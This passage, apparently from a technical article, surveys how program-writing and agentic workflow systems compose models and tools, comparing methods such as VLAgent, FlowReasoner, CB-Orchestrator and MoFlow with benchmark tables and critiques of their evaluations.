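| Source of the composition | A parser or a trained network | A pretrained language model |
| Modules | Small networks, trained inside the layouts | Finished models and ordinary code |
| What passes between modules | Attention maps | Boxes, text and numbers |
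| What training does to the modules | The answer's gradient adjusts them | Nothing, because no gradient reaches them |

Since the modules already work, a correct program gives a correct answer from the start, as it did with Yi and colleagues' Python functions. But the modules never improve. If the detector misses an object, answering another million questions won't improve the detector, and Xu and colleagues note that the weakest module limits the whole system.

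Text and boxes are easier to read than attention maps, but one module can still use another's output incorrectly. Xu and colleagues show a six-line program for "Do both the people have the same gender?" It locates the people, crops the image, uses a question-answering model to identify the gender, and compares two answers. The cropping module takes a list of boxes but uses only the first, so both answers were about the same girl. Their system, VLAgent, checks each program before running it, first for modules that don't exist and then for logic errors. It repaired this program to crop the two boxes with the highest confidence scores separately.

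### Training the program writer

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that answer questions about sets of objects. The table gives their results, in per cent, on their own benchmark.

| Method | Correct program | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 15.3 | 25.8 |
| ViperGPT | 22.1 | 34.5 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model, no program | – | 38.6 |
| 7B model, imitating correct programs | 77.2 | 73.5 |
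| 7B model, rewarded for right answers | 79.5 | 86.1 |
| 7B model, rewarded for right steps | 95.1 | 93.8 |

VisProg and ViperGPT did worse than a large model that answered directly, so writing a program doesn't help if the program is usually wrong. The trained models learned from 80,000 examples, and their engine had a calorie table. The best untrained baseline reached 51.2% with access to external tools. The benchmark tests exactly the operations that the program language provides, which favors the approach.

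The last two rows differ only in the reward. A reward for right answers gives 0 both to a program that confuses MIN with MAX and to a nonsensical one. Cheng and colleagues instead run every part of the program and compare the objects each part returns with those from the matching part of the correct program. The score for each part is the number of objects in both sets divided by the number in either. In the noodle example, a program with MIN in place of MAX scores 1 for its FILTER step, which returns the right five packets, and 0 for its SELECT step. A program whose filter returned eight packets, including the five correct ones, would score 5/8 for that step. The model can learn from these scores which parts to keep, but the method needs a correct program for every training question, as training on expert layouts did.

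### Template, realised graph and trace

Programs of this kind now do more than answer questions about images. A coding assistant, for example, may search a repository, propose a change, run the tests and have a second model review the result. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) call such a workflow an agentic computation graph in their survey of 77 works, *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*. Its nodes are model calls, searches, tool calls and checks, and its arrows show which steps depend on which. It resembles the computation graph of a neural network, but the feedback is a score, a test result or a written comment instead of a gradient.

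Yue and colleagues distinguish three things that papers often conflate. The template is the reusable design. The realised graph is the structure the system uses for one input. The execution trace records what happened at each step, along with the cost. For example, a template might specify planning, searching, running code and verifying, with one more search if the first fails. If the first search succeeds, the realised graph has no second search. The trace contains the documents found, the code's output, the verifier's decision and the number of tokens used.

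By this definition, a workflow with branches can still be static, because its designer wrote the branches in advance. In a dynamic workflow, the system decides some of the structure at run time. It can select an existing structure, generate a new one before execution, or edit the structure during execution.

*CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) selects a workflow for each mathematics problem from a pool. Workflow 31 asks a model for three solutions with different prompts, then has it choose the most consistent one. Workflow 3 first asks for an analysis of the problem and includes it in all three requests. In training, workflow 31 solved a problem about repeating decimals that workflow 3 got wrong, and the reverse happened with a problem about a polar curve. One test question was how many integers n from 1 to 1,000 make n/1375 a terminating decimal. Since 1375 = 11 × 5³, n must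 be a multiple of 11, which gives 90. The selector sent this question to workflow 31, which answered correctly in all five runs.

*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a new workflow for each query. One query asked for code that invents hourly traffic data for several types of vehicle, saves the data and plots them. The model wrote a workflow that makes up to three attempts at the code. After each failed attempt, the workflow asks a model to analyse the error and adds the analysis to the next prompt. It repeats this procedure several times, collects the solutions that pass the tests, and has a model choose among them. For an easier query, splitting a string into words, the trained model wrote a much shorter workflow.

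*Can Image Agents Complete Visual Commissions?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs such as preparing a set of promotional images for a tea house. The paper's agent, V-Protocol, writes a graph of operations and revises it as it inspects the material. If a price list changes after the agent has used it to draw a menu and a poster, the software around the agent marks both images as out of date and blocks later steps from relying on them until the agent has dealt with the change. The agent can add new operations while keeping the work that is still valid.

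V-Protocol completed 69.0% of 600 tasks, where completing a task means passing every check on it. SCOPE, the best competing agent, completed 42.0% with the same controlling model and image generator. Because SCOPE also adapts as it runs, this comparison doesn't show what editing adds to a fixed workflow. V-Protocol passed 94.5% of the individual checks, but with more than nine per task, even a low failure rate makes many tasks fail. Only 58% of the most complete commissions passed.

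### Learning to write workflows

FlowReasoner first learns by imitating about 1,400 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had improved its own workflows over several rounds, and then by reinforcement learning. For each query, the model writes five candidates, and each gets a score that reflects how many tests its solutions pass, how complex its code is and how varied its workflows are. The training rule subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of five candidates score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so the successes get +1.22 and the failures −0.82. The average serves as the baseline does in REINFORCE. If all five candidates fail with equal scores, the normalized scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is one reason for starting with imitation.

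The table gives the combined accuracy on three collections of programming problems. The workflows call o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, to solve the problems.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, one call | 71.4 |
| Best workflow designed by people | 74.2 |
| MaAS, an earlier workflow generator | 76.8 |
| FlowReasoner (14B), imitation only | 81.5 |
| FlowReasoner (14B), with reinforcement learning | 81.9 |

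FlowReasoner has a large lead over a single call, but unlike the single call, it revised each workflow for ten rounds using its pass rate on that same problem as feedback. Most users can't supply tests for their questions. Reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points, or 1.6 points in a smaller version of the model.

It is also unclear how much of the lead over MaAS comes from better workflows. Gao and colleagues ran the earlier generators in their original configurations, which may not have used o1-mini. When they ran FlowReasoner's workflows on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the scores on the three collections were 59.8, 94.5 and 82.3, slightly below the 60.3, 95.4 and 84.2 they list for MaAS. FlowReasoner still beat a single GPT-4o-mini call by 3 to 11 points.

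Other generators use different training signals. Workflow-R1 (2026), as Yue and colleagues summarise it, builds a workflow over several turns and rewards groups of thinking and acting steps rather than the workflow as a whole. G-Designer decides which agents in a team should exchange messages, using a variational graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into a few numbers and builds new graphs from such numbers. Its training objective penalises communication between agents.

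### Choosing from a pool

Writing a good workflow for every query is a hard programming problem, and Sun and colleagues argue that choosing a workflow is much easier. They treat the choice as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which an agent sees a situation, picks one option and learns only that option's reward.

They first build the pool. For each of 119 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, a language model writes a workflow and revises it if it fails. This produced 68 workflows, at least one of which solved 72.3% of the training problems. To train the selector, they turn the text of the problem q and the code of the workflow w into vectors with a frozen text model, and join the two into one vector x. The selector picks the workflow with the highest value of

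f(x) + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x), with A = λI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ

where f is a small network that predicts the reward and the sum covers the pairs already tried. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliar pairs. In these experiments α = 0.1, λ = 0.5, and x has a squared length of 2. A pair unlike anything tried before therefore gets a bonus of 0.1 × √(2/0.5) = 0.2. After ten trials of pairs almost identical to it, the bonus is about 0.03. So the selector would try an unfamiliar workflow with a predicted reward of 0.60 before a familiar one at 0.75.

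The selector trained on about 30 of the workflows. Trying each of them on every training problem would have taken about 3,600 runs, but the bandit used at most 1,200. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. All methods call GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| One plain call | 46.3 | 71.8 |
| Several agents debate (fixed) | 48.5 | 70.3 |
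| AFlow, one workflow found by search | 51.3 | 81.7 |
| MaAS | 51.8 | 82.2 |
| Random workflow from the pool | 48.0 | 81.6 |
| Linear selector, settled on one workflow | 52.6 | 82.1 |
| CB-Orchestrator | 53.9 | 84.1 |

On MBPP, a random choice from the pool gains almost ten points over a plain call, and learning to choose adds another 2.4, so most of the benefit there comes from having decent workflows in the pool. On MATH, the random choice gains little and learning matters more, but a selector that always uses the same workflow comes within 1.3 points of the full method, a difference of about six of the 486 test problems.

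On MATH, CB-Orchestrator used 6.1 million tokens in total, including building the pool and 800 rounds of training, and scored 54.4%. The workflow search methods AFlow and MaAS used 67.5 million and 7.6 million tokens. The debate needed no training but used 13.7 million tokens on the test problems, about six times as many as CB-Orchestrator.

### Searching for trade-offs

All of these methods produce one balance between accuracy and resource use, and a different balance needs a new run. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) searches for a set of balances at once. Suppose workflow A is right 70% of the time and uses 2,000 tokens, B is right 80% of the time and uses 10,000, and C is right 75% of the time and uses 12,000. B is better than C because it is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. The choice between A and B depends on whether a percentage point of accuracy is worth more than 800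 tokens.

MoFlow searches for workflows that offer different trade-offs among accuracy, token use, the number of successive model calls, consistency across repeated runs and robustness to rewording. It discards a workflow if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It builds workflows one edit at a time in a search tree, with a language model proposing up to four edits at each step. An unfinished workflow can't run, so a small network estimates how good it could become. Each point in the tree stores the set of trade-offs reachable from there. A user who states a preference after the search gets a workflow by lookup.

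Lu and colleagues measure such a set by its hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that it improves on. Averaged over six benchmarks, MoFlow scored 24.0 and the best of six earlier generators scored 21.7, even though the earlier generators had a separate run for each of the eleven test preferences. A search took between 116 and 597 million tokens. A second version, which reused the results of 801 workflows from earlier searches, scored 24.4 with about 3 million tokens. The comparison does not include a single model call.

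### One workflow per task or per query

MoFlow can also run a small search for each query, which directly tests whether workflows should be tailored to individual questions. Each search scored candidate workflows on repeated runs and paraphrases of the same question. Lu and colleagues then divided the hypervolume on inputs the search hadn't used by the hypervolume on inputs it had. A ratio well below 1 means the search overfit.

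| Benchmark | Tokens per problem, search per task | Tokens per problem, search per query | Ratio, per task | Ratio, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 2,100 | 20,100 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 5,600 | 23,000 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 2,800 | 32,500 | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 102,700 | 115,300 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The ratio is 1.95 because the questions used for the search happened to be harder than the others. Workflows fitted to one query used up to 11.6 times as many tokens to run and did no better on the other objectives. The search probably favored lucky workflows, since a handful of runs is too few to distinguish them from good ones. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zixu Wang and colleagues, who found that a few top-ranked workflows per task covered as many queries as a generator that wrote a workflow for each query.

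This does not necessarily contradict FlowReasoner's results, because the two had different information about each query. FlowReasoner's test cases check the code, so a workflow that passes them has very likely solved the problem. When such a check is available, finding a workflow that fits one query is close to solving that query.

### Routing between whole models

The simplest graph of this kind has one step, in which a router picks the model that answers. The aim is usually to save money. Suppose a fast model costs 1 unit per question and gets 70% right, and a slow model costs 10 and gets 90% right, including everything the fast one gets right. A perfect router would send only the fast model's failures to the slow model and get 90% right at an average cost of 3.7. Sending a random 30% of questions to the slow model costs the same and gets 76% right. A real router falls between the two,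 and is only worth using if it clearly beats the random split.

The best-known test of a router in a product came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals such as users switching models, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, users could again choose between fast and slow answers. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn automatic routing for users on its free and cheapest plans, who would get the fast model unless they asked for the slower one. Users may resent waiting for a slow answer even if the router was right to choose the slower model, so correctness alone is a poor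 predictor of whether they will accept a router.

How well routers and workflows perform also depends on their base models. When Lu and colleagues reran the AIME comparison with four base models, one earlier generator, EvoMAS, had a hypervolume of 28.7 with GPT-5 Mini but 7.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A company's best workflow may therefore not be the best after it replaces its models.

### Which router failures return

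The modules stay frozen while the router learns, so earlier results for a workflow remain accurate. Sun and colleagues can therefore retrain their predictor on every result collected so far, which Rosenbaum and colleagues could not do.

Collapse still occurs, though for a different reason. In Sun and colleagues' test, the linear selector settled on one workflow, which they attribute to the difficulty of capturing complicated relationships between the vectors. There is a simpler explanation if the selector used the same joined vectors as their main method. Its score would then be a·φ(q) + b·φ(w), where φ(q) and φ(w) are the query and workflow vectors. The first term is the same for every workflow, so once exploration ends, the same workflow would score highest for every query, however much training data there was. The full method avoids this because its network can model interactions between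 the two vectors.

Credit assignment is harder than before. Yue and colleagues call it the field's hardest methodological problem, since a gain might come from a new connection, a new checking step, a reworded prompt or just more computation. They recommend that papers report the number of model calls, tokens, retries and edits alongside accuracy. They also cite OneFlow (2026), which argues that a strong single agent can reproduce some of the gains of multi-agent workflows when all the roles use the same underlying model.

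A workflow can also perform worse than a plain call to a model. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ADAS, which has a model write agent designs as code, averaged 70.4% over four benchmarks, while a plain GPT-4o-mini call averaged 73.2%. Gao and colleagues found that open-weight models often wrote faulty workflows when they had no existing one to start from.

### When a fixed workflow is enough

Yue and colleagues conclude that a fixed workflow is often sufficient if there are few enough possible operations to search, the score used to compare workflows is trustworthy, and the work is repetitive. Their main example is code with unit tests. A fixed workflow is also cheaper to run and easier to debug. Selecting a workflow from a pool makes sense when queries differ mainly in difficulty, and generating new ones makes sense when queries need different kinds of steps. Editing the workflow during the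 run suits jobs whose early steps reveal something no plan could have included, such as a failed tool or a changed price list.

MoFlow's results support starting with a simple workflow. On GPQA-Diamond and hard mathematics problems, the workflows it chose for whole tasks needed only one round of model calls, even when only accuracy counted. Parallel calls count as one round, so some of these workflows may have taken a vote among several answers. On SWE-Bench, where a model must find and fix a fault in a real code repository, the chosen workflows averaged 6.5 rounds.
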